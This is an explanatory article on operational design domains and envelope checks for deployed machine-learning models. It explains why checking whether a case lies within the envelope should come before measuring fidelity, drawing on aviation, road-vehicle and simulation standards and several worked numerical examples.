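# Checking the operational envelope before measuring a deployed model's fidelity

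## What are an operational envelope and a model's fidelity?

An operational envelope is the set of conditions in which someone claims that a model works. The model's fidelity is how closely its outputs agree with the truth. The two are connected because fidelity is measured under particular conditions, and the result may be a poor guide to the model's fidelity under any others.

### From instruments to models

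Suppose a laboratory has compared a thermometer with a reference standard at several points between 0 and 100 °C. Within that range, users can trust its readings to within a known error. At 150 °C the thermometer may still show a number that looks just as reliable, so users have to know the range and stay inside it.

The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), which maintains the international vocabulary of measurement, calls such limits an instrument's "rated operating conditions." These conditions must hold during a measurement for the instrument to perform as designed. They generally give intervals for both the quantity being measured and any "influence quantity" in the surroundings. For instance, a balance might be accurate up to 200 grams, but only in a room between 15 and 30 °C.

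A machine-learning model has the same weakness. It returns an output for almost any input in the right format, so a pedestrian detector tested in daylight will also process an image of a snowstorm at night. A model's *context* is the set of measurable conditions in which it is being used at a given moment, including its inputs. For the detector, these are the image, the light level, the rain and perhaps the state of the lens. An *envelope* is any stated region of contexts in which someone claims the model works.

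The simplest envelope is a list of ranges, one for each condition. This is often too simple because the limits depend on one another. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car, whose smallest possible turning radius depends on its speed. The paper describes an envelope with *predicates*, which are functions that return true or false. A context belongs to the envelope when it satisfies every predicate. In a toy case with two numbers, x₁ and x₂, the predicates x₁ ≥ 0, x₂ ≥ 0 and x₁ + x₂ ≤ 2 define a triangle, which separate ranges for x₁ and x₂ can't describe.

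An *envelope check* is the predicate for the envelope as a whole. If c is the context and E the envelope, the ideal check is

g(c) = 1 if c lies in E, and g(c) = 0 if it does not.

A real check works from sensor readings and approximations, so it makes mistakes. A *false admission* is a context outside the envelope that the check admits, and a *false exclusion* is a context inside the envelope that it rejects. The *admission rate* is the share of cases that the check admits, and *in-envelope fidelity* is the model's fidelity on the admitted cases alone. If the check admits 800 cases out of 1,000 and the model is right in 760 of those 800, the admission rate is 80% and the in-envelope fidelity is 95%.

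### The whole system and its learned component

The best-known kind of envelope is the *operational design domain* (ODD), the operating conditions under which a system or a machine-learning component is designed to function. ASAM, a standards body for the car industry, gives the examples of a low-speed shuttle, whose ODD may consist of fixed urban routes shared with pedestrians and cyclists, and a motorway driving system, whose ODD may be limited to four-lane divided roads in dry weather.

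A learned model is usually one part of a larger product, and the model's limits can differ from the product's. In *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues (2023) start from the product's *operational domain*, which is all the foreseeable conditions in which the product has to work. Designers then allocate some or all of that domain to each layer of the system, and each layer's share is its operational design domain (ODD).

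Their example is an aircraft's flight envelope, the permitted combinations of altitude and Mach number (airspeed as a multiple of the local speed of sound). The designers assign the takeoff phase to a learned component, which covers Mach 0 to 0.4 at altitudes from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above it. The component consists of a model and the software that prepares its inputs and processes its outputs. There is too little training data on takeoffs below sea level, so the model's ODD begins at 0 feet. An aircraft taking off from an airfield 500 feet below sea level is therefore within its flight envelope and the component's ODD, but outside the model's ODD. The component must detect this case and not pass it to the model.

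The inner region, the model's ODD, can equal the domain of the whole system or exceed it for robustness, according to Kaakai and colleagues. The written region can also be wrong. Heavy cargo aircraft often pass Mach 0.4 during takeoff, so if the product turns out to serve them, the region in use reaches Mach 0.5 and the specification was missing a requirement. The road standard ISO 34503 has a separate term, "target operational domain", for the conditions a system may actually meet, as *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?* (2024) explains.

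### What "fidelity" can refer to

Fidelity means agreement with a reference, and people use the word for at least four different comparisons. Here it means agreement with *ground truth* unless another reference is named. Ground truth is the correct answer, established independently of the model. For example, a hospital might score a tumour classifier against biopsy results.

Engineers who build simulations mean agreement between the simulator and the real system it represents. Mertens and Denil (2025), in *Reusing Model Validation Methods for the Continuous Validation of Digital Twins*, study this for digital twins, which are models that their owners keep updating with data from one particular machine, in their case a gantry crane of the kind found in ports. One of their measures is the root mean square error,

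d = √( (1/N) Σ (Pᵢ − Dᵢ)² ),

where Pᵢ is the simulator's prediction at point i, Dᵢ the measurement on the real machine and N the number of points. They also use the largest relative error anywhere in the run, which exposes a brief but serious failure that an average can hide. So even with the reference fixed, a fidelity figure depends on the choice of measure.

Simulation engineers sometimes also confuse fidelity with detail. Zeigler (2019), in *Introduction to Iterative System Computational Foundations and DEVS*, warns that "high fidelity" can carry a tacit assumption that a detailed model must be accurate. A very detailed model can be badly wrong if some of the parts it models in detail behave differently from the real ones.

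Fidelity can also mean agreement between the installed model and the trained one. Engineers often store a model's weights at lower precision so that it fits on a small chip, then test whether the compressed copy still gives the same outputs. The copy can pass this test even if the original model is poor. Lastly, researchers use fidelity to describe how well an *explanation* of a model's output matches the computation that produced it, whether or not the output is correct.

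### What "calibration" can refer to

The JCGM defines calibration as a two-step operation. The first step establishes how an instrument's indications relate to the values of measurement standards, with the uncertainties in both. The second uses that relation to turn an indication into a measurement result. The relation holds under specified conditions, so the thermometer's calibration between 0 and 100 °C does not cover 150 °C.

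In statistics and machine learning, a model's predicted probabilities are calibrated when they match observed frequencies. For example, it should rain on about 70% of the days for which a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain.

A *decision threshold* can also be calibrated, and this sense of calibration matters most for envelopes. Christensen and colleagues compute a score α(x) between 0 and 1 that rises as a context x gets closer to recorded operating conditions. A context counts as inside the envelope when α(x) ≥ ζ. They set the threshold ζ using examples that were not used to build the score, together with a stated limit on false exclusions. A *calibrated envelope* is one whose boundary was set from data in this way to meet a stated error rate or performance level. A model can have a calibrated envelope without having calibrated probabilities, and vice versa.

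### Where the ideas come from

The earliest source of these ideas is simulation, where Bernard Zeigler introduced the *experimental frame* in the 1970s, according to *Context, Composition, Automation, and Communication* (2023). The wider framework it belongs to first appeared in his 1976 book *Theory of Modeling and Simulation*. An experimental frame specifies the conditions under which someone observes a system or experiments with it. For a study of how lightning starts forest fires, the frame might consist of lightning, rain, wind and smoke. A more detailed frame would add vegetation moisture and the amount of unburned material.

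A frame implemented in software typically has three parts: a generator that feeds inputs to the system, a transducer that analyses the outputs, and an acceptor that monitors whether the desired conditions hold. The acceptor is an early form of the envelope check. In Zeigler's example of two people exchanging greetings, it stops the simulation as soon as both are speaking or both are listening. Zeigler also treats validity as a relation between a model, a system and a frame, so a model can't be called valid without specifying a frame. In the most basic form of validity, the model's behaviour agrees with the system's, within a tolerance, in every experiment the frame allows.

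In 1979 a committee of the Society for Computer Simulation gave simulation users a standard vocabulary for this in *Terminology for model credibility*, published under the names of Schlesinger, Crosbie and colleagues. The *domain of applicability* is the set of conditions for which people have tested a computer model, compared it with reality as far as possible and judged it fit for use. The *range of accuracy* is the agreement with reality that they have demonstrated inside that domain. Validation means showing that a model is accurate enough for its intended use "within its domain of applicability". Under these definitions, nobody can state a model's range of accuracy without first stating its domain. Mertens and Denil conclude that anyone who uses a model outside its domain, or for a new purpose, has to validate it again.

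A *validity frame* turns the domain of applicability into something that a computer can store and query. Mittal, Eslampanah and colleagues (2023), in *Towards an Ontological Framework for Validity Frames*, define it as the set of contexts in which a model can replace the real system for questions about chosen properties. They demonstrate it on a resistor. One model treats the resistance as constant, and a fuller one lets it vary with temperature. Either model counts as valid in a context if

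|R_real − R_model| ≤ 0.1 Ω,

a threshold they picked only for illustration. They compared both models with the real component at five temperatures. The fuller model passed every time, while the constant one failed at 180 °C. Treating everything between two passing measurements as valid, they inferred a frame of 31 to 144 °C for the constant model and 31 to 180 °C for the fuller one. The constant model really stops being valid somewhere between 144 and 180 °C, and the experiment does not show where. Mittal and colleagues therefore distinguish the full set of conditions in which a model is valid, which may be infinite and which no one can test exhaustively, from the frame that an engineer infers. Envelopes in practice are of the inferred kind.

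Limits can also move with the surroundings. Van Mierlo, Oakes and colleagues, in *Exploring Validity Frames in Practice*, tested a resistor model that takes the component to be as warm as the air around it. A real resistor heats up as current flows, so the model's error grows with the voltage. In air at 50 °C the model was valid from 0 to 48.1 volts, with a tolerance of 0.001 amperes, and at other air temperatures the upper limit was different. (The paper also mentions a tolerance of 0.1 amperes, but the errors it plots stay below 0.02 even at 100 volts, so that figure would have set no limit at all.)

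Once software can read the frame, it can choose between models while a system is running. Biglari and Denil (2023), in *Real-Time Adaptive Abstraction and Approximation Using Validity Frames*, did this for a simulated car deciding whether to change lanes. Two models predict where the other cars will be by assuming that those cars keep to their lanes. A third also simulates the other cars' lane changes, which takes far more computation. When the car ahead is not signalling, the first two models are valid and the simulated car changes lanes. When the car ahead signals, only the third model is valid, and the simulated car stays in its lane. *Decision Oriented Technique (DOTechnique)* (2025) uses the same kind of lane-change system to look for a simulation model's region of validity through the decisions that depend on the model.

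The ODD arose separately, in the car industry. Most other definitions follow the one in J3016, the driving automation terminology published by the engineering society SAE International. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) quotes the 2018 version, which defines an ODD as the operating conditions for which a driving automation system, or a feature of one, is specifically designed. These conditions include restrictions of environment, geography and time of day, and may require certain traffic or road features to be present or absent. ISO's *Road Vehicles* standard on specifying ODDs is mainly meant for automation levels 3 and 4, at which a vehicle drives itself only within limits. At level 5 the vehicle can drive everywhere and its ODD is unlimited.

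The concept passed from cars to aviation, where the European regulator defines it for the learned component rather than the whole system. Christensen and colleagues report that other sectors are now following. The University of York's *Defining the operating environment*, a guide to assuring autonomous systems, asks developers to show that a vehicle drives safely within its defined conditions, detects when those conditions no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state, for example by handing control back to a human driver.

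## Why check the envelope before measuring fidelity?

A fidelity score depends on both how well the model works under each kind of condition and how often each kind came up during measurement. Checking the envelope first separates the two. The score then measures how well the model works in the conditions where it is claimed to work, and the admission rate shows how often those conditions held.

This two-step procedure has no established literature or agreed name. Parts of it exist in aviation, road, rail and medical safety, and its theory comes from simulation science and statistics.

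### The procedure and its three verdicts

Someone first has to fix the envelope, a measure of error and the largest acceptable error, τ. The evaluator then takes n cases from actual use and works through four steps:

1. Read the context cᵢ of each case.
2. Run the envelope check g(cᵢ), without looking at whether the model's output was right.
3. Compute the error on the admitted cases only.
4. Return a verdict, with the admission rate beside it.

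If eᵢ is the error on case i (1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, say), the two numbers to report are

admission rate = Σ g(cᵢ) / n,

in-envelope error = Σ g(cᵢ) eᵢ / Σ g(cᵢ).

The verdict is *adequate* if the in-envelope error is at most τ and *inadequate* if it is higher. If the check admits no cases, the second formula divides zero by zero, so there is no error rate to compare with τ and the verdict is *not applicable*. A single live case that the check rejects also gets *not applicable*, whatever the model's output. A very small number of admitted cases gives little more information than none. A model with a true error rate of 2% will get 100 cases in a row right about 13% of the time, so a careful evaluator compares τ with the upper end of a confidence interval for the error rate.

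"Inadequate" and "not applicable" call for different responses. An inadequate model needs repair. When the verdict is "not applicable", the model may be fine, and the user needs a fallback or the developers need data from the new conditions. An engineer who skips the check may blame the model for errors during a week of snow that was outside its envelope, and retrain it unnecessarily.

Another reason to check the envelope first is that the check uses only the context, so it can run before anyone uses the output. Measuring fidelity requires the true answer, which may arrive weeks later, as with a biopsy, or never.

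*Unsupervised Data Drift Monitoring for Deployed Deepfake Speech Detectors* (2026) uses a very similar scheme. A monitor sorts each recording into a known, borderline or novel region. The system accepts the detector's decision automatically in known regions and sends everything else for review. The evaluation counts each recording as correctly trusted, wrongly trusted or alerted, and an alert counts the same whether the detector was right or wrong. "Wrongly trusted" is the critical failure, but it covers both false admissions and ordinary mistakes on familiar recordings. These need different fixes, so it would help to count them separately.

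If the envelope were defined as the set of inputs on which the model is right, checking whether a new input falls inside it would require the correct answer, which the model is there to supply. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) calls this set the *model scope* and distinguishes it from the ODD and from the *in-distribution domain*, which holds data from the same distribution as the training set. The three overlap but aren't identical. A model can get an out-of-distribution (OOD) input right, which is what people mean by generalisation, and it can get an in-distribution input wrong, for instance when an attacker has altered an image in ways that people can't see.

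Software can enforce the order. Khedr, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *A System-of-Systems Case Study for the Verification of Composed Digital Twins*, model a greenhouse in which each plant pot has a moisture sensor, a pump and a digital twin that advises when to water. They treat the limits of the domain as "relevance" and closeness to the real pot as "fidelity". The function that computes the watering advice can run only if it meets the precondition 0 ≤ moisture ≤ 100. A separate fidelity condition requires the model's moisture to be within ε of the real pot's. A developer can prove many of the domain limits from the code alone, but checking fidelity needs measurements from a real pot, and so far the models have run only in simulation. The domain limits are also very loose. They exclude impossible values, but a pot at 3% moisture passes even if nobody has tested the model on soil that dry.

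### What a pooled score hides

Suppose a model handles 10,000 cases in a month. It makes errors on 2% of the 8,000 cases inside its envelope and on 20% of the 2,000 outside it. That gives 160 + 400 = 560 errors, a pooled error rate of 5.6%. The next month has better weather, and 9,000 of the 10,000 cases fall inside the envelope. The pooled error rate drops to 3.8%, although the model hasn't changed.

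Pooling can also hide a real decline. Suppose the weather stays good in the third month, but a worn camera doubles the error inside the envelope. The pooled error returns to 5.6%, the same as at the start.

| Month | Errors inside | Errors outside | Pooled error | In-envelope error | Admission rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 160 of 8,000 | 400 of 2,000 | 5.6% | 2% | 80% |
| 2 | 180 of 9,000 | 200 of 1,000 | 3.8% | 2% | 90% |
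| 3 | 360 of 9,000 | 200 of 1,000 | 5.6% | 4% | 90% |

Comparisons between models can mislead in the same way. A second model might have 3% error inside the same envelope and 25% outside, making it worse than the first model in both. If its owner runs it inside the envelope 95% of the time, its pooled error is 4.1%, so it appears more accurate than the first model, whose pooled error is 5.6%.

Self-driving cars present a similar problem. Under California's historical reporting rules, companies testing them on public roads reported their mileage and their disengagements, when the automated system stops driving and a person takes over. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, point out that the companies chose their own vehicles, routes and surroundings, so a disengagement rate reflects the driving conditions as well as the system. The state never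 meant the reports as a ranking. Federal crash reports also leave out the miles driven. A study of 7.14 million miles by Waymo cars without a human driver included the mileage and compared the crashes with human benchmarks, but that comparison still depends on matching the geography, road types and operational design domain (ODD). Lin and colleagues conclude that the domain is part of the claim and can't be a qualification added afterwards. Their position paper has no new measurements, but the arithmetic above is enough to support this point.

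All these figures assume a perfect check. Suppose that in the first month the check wrongly admits 200 of the 2,000 outside cases, and that the model's error on them is also 20%. The admitted cases now contain 160 + 40 = 200 errors in 8,200, so the measured in-envelope error is about 2.4% instead of 2%. In general,

measured error = e_in + s (e_out − e_in),

where e_in and e_out are the true error rates inside and outside, and s is the share of false admissions among the admitted cases. The error rate on the false admissions may well differ from 20%. They got through because they resemble inside cases, which might make them easier for the model, or might mean that they differ in some way the check can't see and the model handles badly. If the model got all 200 right, the measured error would be just under 2%, and if it got all of them wrong, 4.4%. With τ at 3%, the verdict would depend on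 those 200 cases.

False exclusions can instead lower the measured error. If the check wrongly rejects 400 inside cases that happen to include 60 of the 160 errors, the measured error falls from 2% to 1.3%. The admission rate also falls, from 80% to 76%, which may be the only visible sign of the false exclusions.

### An example from Airbus Helicopters

Helicopters have no sensor for their own weight, so crews work from a deliberately pessimistic sum of the empty weight, crew, fuel and payload. A more accurate estimate would improve terrain warnings and help engineers judge how much life the mechanical parts have left. *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (Valot, Mechouche and colleagues, 2026) describes a neural network, trained on data from Airbus helicopters in service, that estimates the weight during takeoff.

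The network's input is a table of 14 flight parameters, such as speed, altitude and engine power, at 25 time steps half a second apart, covering about 12 seconds. The ODD sets a lower and an upper limit for each parameter, which must hold at every step. These limits may be narrower than the range the sensors can deliver, either because the data are too sparse in some region or because the model "behaves poorly" there. The envelope check is a set of simple rules that outputs *validity = True* if the inputs are within the limits and *False* otherwise. A separate detector for out-of-distribution inputs is planned at the level of the whole system, since 14 values can each be within limits and still form a combination absent from the network's training data.

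The network's last layer keeps every estimate between the empty weight and the maximum takeoff weight, so the estimate looks believable even for a takeoff far outside the ODD. Nobody can measure the error in flight, because there is no true weight to compare the estimate with. The envelope check is therefore the only one of the two steps that anyone can carry out while the model is in use.

The fidelity requirement applies inside the ODD. The mean absolute error must be below 3% of the maximum takeoff weight, or 150 kg for a helicopter with a 5,000 kg limit. On 2,110 test cases that the developers had kept out of training, the error was 1.9%. The estimates must also explain more than 80% of the variance in the true weights, and they explained 84.9%.

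A test set is only a sample, so Valot and colleagues add a requirement about the *ODD population*, their term for all possible data in the ODD. With a probability of at least 99%, the error over that population must be within 5% of the error on the test set. The 5% is relative, so if the test error is at its limit of 3%, the population error can be up to 3.15%.

This requirement fixes how many test cases they need. Let M be the mean absolute error and σ the standard deviation of the absolute errors. An average over n cases has a standard error of σ/√n, and a 99% confidence interval reaches 2.576 standard errors to each side. The interval has to fit within 5% of M:

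2.576 σ/√n < 0.05 M, which gives n > (2.576 σ / 0.05 M)².

If σ equals M, n must be at least about 2,650. Valot and colleagues arrive at a minimum of 1,811, which implies that σ is about 0.83 of M. Their 2,110 cases are therefore enough, but would have been about 540 short if σ had equalled M. Halving the margin to 2.5% would take four times as many cases. Valot and colleagues also drew 10,000 random resamples from the test errors, which avoids assuming a normal distribution. The upper end of the resulting interval was below 2% of the maximum takeoff weight.

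This calculation only makes sense once the ODD exists, because the ODD defines the population that the 99% refers to. It also assumes that the test cases resemble the takeoffs the fleet will perform. If the fleet mostly flies near one edge of the ODD, the average error could be different even when every takeoff is within the ODD.

The accuracy figures come from the trained model. For them to apply to the onboard computer too, Valot and colleagues require the installed copy to give outputs bit-for-bit identical to the trained model's. Eight of the nine combinations of processor, compiler settings and number format that they list achieved this. The ninth failed because its processor instructions rounded differently. They don't report what share of takeoffs will end with *validity = False* and no usable weight, which an operator would want to know.

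### What the European aviation regulator asks for

The helicopter project follows a 2024 concept paper from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) on machine learning that assists people or works alongside them. The paper lists objectives for anyone seeking approval, and two of them correspond closely to the two steps. Objective EXP-05 is that the system can monitor whether its inputs are within the ODD, in range and distribution. EXP-06 is that it can monitor whether its outputs are within specified performance limits. EXP-07 adds monitoring of the model's confidence, and EXP-08 requires recording the results of all three.

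EASA lists these as separate objectives and prescribes no order. An applicant could run all the monitors at once and raise an alarm if any of them fails. But EXP-05 suggests a dependence, because it describes the ODD as the region in which performance "is guaranteed". Outside that region, there is no guaranteed level for EXP-06 to compare with. Output monitoring is also weaker than measuring fidelity when the truth is unavailable in flight. For the weight estimator, a test of whether the output lies in the permitted range would never fail, because the last layer keeps it there. An operator can use the EXP-08 recordings to compute the procedure's admission rate after the flight.

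German researchers have already flight-tested a monitor built with this guidance in mind, but the guidance is not yet binding. EASA (2026) published a proposed third issue of the concept paper, with comments due by 12 August. It extends the guidance to more autonomous systems and to further techniques such as reinforcement learning. EASA is developing formal rules separately. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, the agency published its first proposed AI regulations in November 2025 and had yet to respond to public comments on them in September 2026.

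### Is the procedure circular?

Measuring fidelity seems to come first, because we need fidelity measurements to find where a model works before we can draw an envelope around that region. The resistor models in the previous section got their validity frames from comparisons with the real component, and Valot and colleagues allow the ODD to shrink where their network performs badly.

During development, developers measure fidelity across many conditions before they draw the envelope's boundary and freeze it. The envelope check comes first in the later evaluation, which uses new cases that had no part in drawing the boundary. The evaluator checks these cases against the envelope, then measures fidelity again on the cases that fall inside the boundary.

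The reasoning is circular if the same cases are used both to define the envelope and to measure fidelity within it. Suppose a model makes errors 5% of the time in every condition. A developer divides the conditions into 100 regions, tests 20 cases in each and keeps only the regions with no errors. The chance of no errors in 20 cases is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so about 36 regions remain. The in-envelope error on those test cases is 0% by construction, but on new cases from the same regions it will be 5%, because those regions passed by chance.

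New test data remove this circularity, but only for one test. If the developers see the result, trim the envelope and test again on the same data, the circularity returns. Each time they redraw the envelope, they need either fresh cases or a statistical correction for having seen the earlier results. Fresh cases can be scarce, especially near the edges of an envelope, where the conditions rarely occur.

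Some envelopes avoid the problem because they aren't based on the model's errors. The greenhouse limits come from physics, and a motorway system's ODD may come from a product decision about where to sell it. Such an envelope can be poorly chosen, but measuring fidelity inside it is still a fair test.

### Does selection flatter the score?

Leaving a scan that falls outside the envelope out of the score doesn't help the patient, who still needs a diagnosis. The procedure also gives developers a motive to draw the envelope narrowly. In the first month of the example, a developer might admit only the 3,000 easiest cases, which include 15 errors, and so report an in-envelope error of 0.5% instead of 2%. The other 545 errors would still happen if people kept using the model's outputs for the excluded cases.

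The admission rate exposes the trick, since it falls from 80% to 30%. It doesn't settle whether the narrower envelope is worse, because that depends on what happens to the rejected cases. If a is the admission rate and h is the error rate of the fallback, such as a human reader, then

overall error = a · e_in + (1 − a) · h.

Suppose the fallback makes errors on 5% of cases. The overall error rate is then 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 5% = 2.6% with the wider envelope and 0.3 × 0.5% + 0.7 × 5% = 3.65% with the narrow one. The narrow envelope leads to more errors overall, even though the model's error rate inside it is lower. If the fallback were nearly perfect, the ranking would reverse. When all errors are equally harmful, the best policy is to admit a case whenever the model's expected error on it is lower than the fallback's.

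Fidelity measured inside the envelope shows whether the model works where its developers claim it does. To judge whether people are safe, the evaluator has to assess the whole system, including the fallback, and count every case. The evaluator can also score rejected cases separately when their true answers become known, which helps show where the envelope could safely be expanded.

It also matters who draws the boundary. Lin and colleagues note that the operator of a deployed system usually holds the best data about it and may also define the events and choose the comparisons. They still want operators involved, since a serious evaluation is often impossible without the operators' data, but they recommend open definitions, outside audits and independent replication. For envelopes, a simple addition would be to fix the boundary and a minimum admission rate before anyone sees the results.

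### When fidelity itself is the gate

Some systems don't use a list of permitted contexts and instead decide from the model's recent accuracy. *OpenTwin* (Zhang, Hossen and colleagues, 2026) describes one for mobile phone networks whose parts come from different vendors. Third-party programs in such a network propose actions, such as putting a radio cell to sleep to save energy. A digital twin predicts the network's measurements after each action, and a gate decides whether the action is allowed.

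The gate puts a range around each prediction and approves the action only if the whole range lies in a safe region. In the simulations, that meant a cell load of at most 50% and a minimum signal quality. The width of the range, q, depends on how well the twin has been predicting:

q_next = max(0, q + γ (miss − α)).

Here "miss" is 1 if the last outcome fell outside its range and 0 if it didn't, γ is a step size, and α is the error budget that the operator sets. With α = 0.1, a miss widens the range by 0.9γ and a hit narrows it by 0.1γ, so the width settles where about one outcome in ten is a miss. If an approved action turns out unsafe, its outcome must have fallen outside its range, so every false approval is a miss. The long-run rate of false approvals per decision therefore can't exceed the budget, even if conditions drift.

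In one set of simulations with drifting conditions and a budget of 5%, false approvals made up 0.16% of decisions in the worst scenario. The gate kept this rate low by being cautious. In another set, with a budget of 30%, it approved 47% of the safe actions and captured about 40% of the achievable energy saving. Of the actions it approved, 7.7% were unsafe. The per-decision rate looks better than this partly because its denominator includes the many actions the gate refused, which is another form of the selection problem.

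A gate like this also adjusts to new conditions only after errors occur in them. After a sudden change in the simulations, the ranges contained the outcome about 84% of the time, against a target of 90%. The runs lasted only 27 to 35 decisions, in which q could grow by at most 1.75 points, but covering the new errors required 3.5 to 9.6. An envelope check could have rejected the first case after the change if someone had included the changed condition in the envelope. The fidelity gate, however, eventually responds to any condition that makes the predictions less accurate, including those nobody listed.

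Zhang and colleagues can work this way because the network's true measurements are available soon after each action, and a wrong approval usually causes a brief loss of service. No measurement of the helicopter's true weight is available. A system with quick feedback could use both an envelope check to reject unfamiliar contexts and a fidelity gate for the cases that check admits.

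## How is an envelope specified in advance?

Experts can write an envelope before anyone has collected data for it. They list the conditions that could affect the model, set limits for each one, and work out which limits depend on other conditions.

Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues (2026), in *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, give a small example from the French research programme Confiance.ai. A model looks for welding defects in photographs, and experts decided which photographs it should accept. The part may appear rotated by up to 30 degrees in either direction and displaced by up to 5 mm. There is also a condition on brightness. Leaving brightness aside, the envelope check is

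g(c) = 1 if |θ| ≤ 30° and d ≤ 5 mm, and g(c) = 0 otherwise,

where θ is the rotation and d the displacement.

Lefebvre Renard and colleagues, who work for the train maker Alstom, use this example to explain the German rail specification DIN DKE SPEC 99004, published in 2025. The specification defines an ODD for AI systems on railways and lists ten purposes for it. One is to help developers find out which sensors or data they need to detect that a system has left its ODD.

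### From a description of use to a table of limits

EASA's 2024 concept paper defines a learned component's operational design domain (ODD) by the range of each operating parameter, the distribution of its values, and the dependencies between parameters. Applicants start from the operating conditions of the whole system and trace the component's parameters back to them. They may need to add parameters that matter only to the component, such as a camera's contrast or the blur that vibration causes. Specialists in the system and the component then check that the list is correct and complete.

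EASA doesn't prescribe a format for specifying an envelope. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026), from the German Aerospace Center, proposes a table that people without training in formal languages can read, adapted from the road standard ISO 34503. Each row includes or excludes a condition and gives its permitted values. For learned components, the paper adds two columns, one for the distribution of the values and one for the sensor that supplies them.

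They try it on an experimental system that warns pilots of an impending mid-air collision and advises them how to avoid it. The advice comes from a precomputed table that is too large for certified aircraft computers, so neural networks compress it. These are some of the rows for the network that gives vertical advice:

| Group | Applies to | Condition | Permitted values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenery | Airspace | Flight rules | Instrument or visual |
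| Dynamic elements | Other aircraft | Type | Airplane |
| Dynamic elements | Other aircraft | Vertical rate | −5,000 to 5,000 ft/min |
| Dynamic elements | Other aircraft | Altitude relative to own aircraft | −10,000 to 10,000 ft |
| Dynamic elements | Other aircraft | Time until loss of separation | 0 to 60 s |
| Dynamic elements | Own aircraft | Pilot reaction time | 0 s |
| Operating parameters | Both aircraft | GPS inaccuracy | None |

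The full system works at altitudes from 10,000 to 66,000 feet, but this network uses only the difference in altitude between the two aircraft. If one climbs and the other descends, each at 5,000 feet per minute, they close a gap of 10,000 feet in 60 seconds, which gives the limits in the fourth row.

The entries for reaction time and GPS error are simplifying assumptions. If taken literally, they put every flight with a human pilot outside the envelope, so the admission rate in service would be zero. A usable specification needs a realistic range for each, and the network needs to be tested across those ranges.

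Werner and colleagues could fill in the distribution column only for conditions with a single permitted value, because the other distributions depend on data that nobody had collected yet. So experts can write the ranges in advance, but they need data to write the distributions that EASA also asks for.

Any condition missing from the table counts as having no effect on the system, and the developers have to confirm this. Werner and colleagues compare their work with an ODD for the same kind of system from MLEAP, an EASA research project. The MLEAP version has six numerical ranges and no entry for the type of aircraft, so helicopters would count as inside it.

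### Separate ranges and dependencies

A list of separate ranges, one for each parameter, describes a box that allows any combination of values within those ranges. A box can include combinations that nobody intended and still exclude ordinary cases.

Suppose an envelope has 14 parameters, as the helicopter weight estimator does, and a developer limits each one to the central 99% of the values expected in service. If the parameters are independent, the share of cases that satisfy all 14 limits is

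0.99¹⁴ ≈ 0.87.

If the parameters were independent, the check would reject about 13% of ordinary cases, even though each limit excludes only 1%. To keep 99% of cases overall, each range would have to keep about 99.93% of its values. In real flights, parameters such as speed, altitude and engine power vary together. The share of cases within all the limits depends on how they vary, but it always lies between 86% and 99%.

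A box drawn around an envelope can include unintended combinations of values. For the triangle from the first section, with x₁ ≥ 0, x₂ ≥ 0 and x₁ + x₂ ≤ 2, half of the smallest surrounding box lies outside the envelope. With a third non-negative number and the same limit on the sum, five-sixths of the box lies outside.

The flight envelope of Kaakai and colleagues has a corner like this. The takeoff component's ranges run from Mach 0 to 0.4 and up to 15,000 feet. An aircraft at Mach 0 and 15,000 feet is within both ranges, but it would have to be standing on a runway at that altitude, and no airport has one, so they cut this corner off the region. Including an impossible combination in the envelope does little harm because it never occurs, but including combinations that are possible and untested is more dangerous because the check will accept them when they do occur.

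The table format of Werner and colleagues sets limits on each parameter separately, so it can't express how one parameter's limits depend on another. Suppose a system could handle visual flight up to 20,000 feet and instrument flight up to 60,000 feet. Its table would have to permit both flight rules and all altitudes up to 60,000 feet, which would wrongly allow visual flight at 50,000 feet. Werner and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and add that the format can't express conditions that depend on time. The table on its own therefore doesn't meet EASA's definition, which includes dependencies between parameters.

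### Formats for road vehicles

The road standard ISO 34503 sets requirements for a hierarchical taxonomy of operating conditions and for a format for writing an ODD. Its top level divides conditions into scenery, environment and dynamic elements, the same three groups that Werner and colleagues use. The standard's final draft explicitly excludes how to monitor the conditions on a running vehicle, so an ODD can follow the standard even if it sets a limit that the vehicle has no sensor to check. BSI's *PAS 1883:2025* (2025), a British guide that used to set out its own taxonomy, now explains how to apply the ISO standard.

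OpenODD expresses the ODD in a form that software can process. ASAM (2025) released version 1.0.0 in April 2025. OpenODD can also describe the "current operational domain", the conditions around a vehicle at a given moment. These conditions correspond to the context in an envelope check.

In the concept document that preceded the standard, ASAM treats an ODD as a function that maps every possible situation to true or false. The draft language has conditional statements, so it can express dependencies. For example, a developer could define heavy rain as more than 5 mm an hour with droplets larger than 1 mm, then exclude motorways from the ODD in heavy rain while keeping city streets in it.

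A developer also has to choose how the ODD treats conditions it doesn't mention. In *permissive* mode, everything in the taxonomy is inside the ODD unless the developer excludes it, and in *restrictive* mode, everything is outside unless the developer includes it. A permissive ODD with no entry for lane width therefore includes lanes 1.5 metres wide, which are too narrow for an ordinary car. Restrictive mode is safer when the developer forgets an entry, because the ODD then wrongly excludes a condition and somebody will probably notice.

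Neither mode helps with a condition that is missing from the taxonomy. ASAM accepts that no taxonomy can be exhaustive and asks only that an ODD be complete relative to the taxonomy it uses. If the taxonomy has no entry for smoke, an ODD can be complete in this sense and still allow a road covered in smoke.

### Errors that stay inside the limits

Kaakai and colleagues sort data by where they lie relative to the ODD. *Nominal* data lie in its interior, *edge cases* have exactly one parameter at an extreme, *corner cases* have two or more parameters at an extreme, and *outliers* lie outside the ODD. EASA uses some of these terms differently. It defines an edge case as a rare value of one parameter, anywhere in its range, so two teams that both report testing "the edge cases" may have tested different things.

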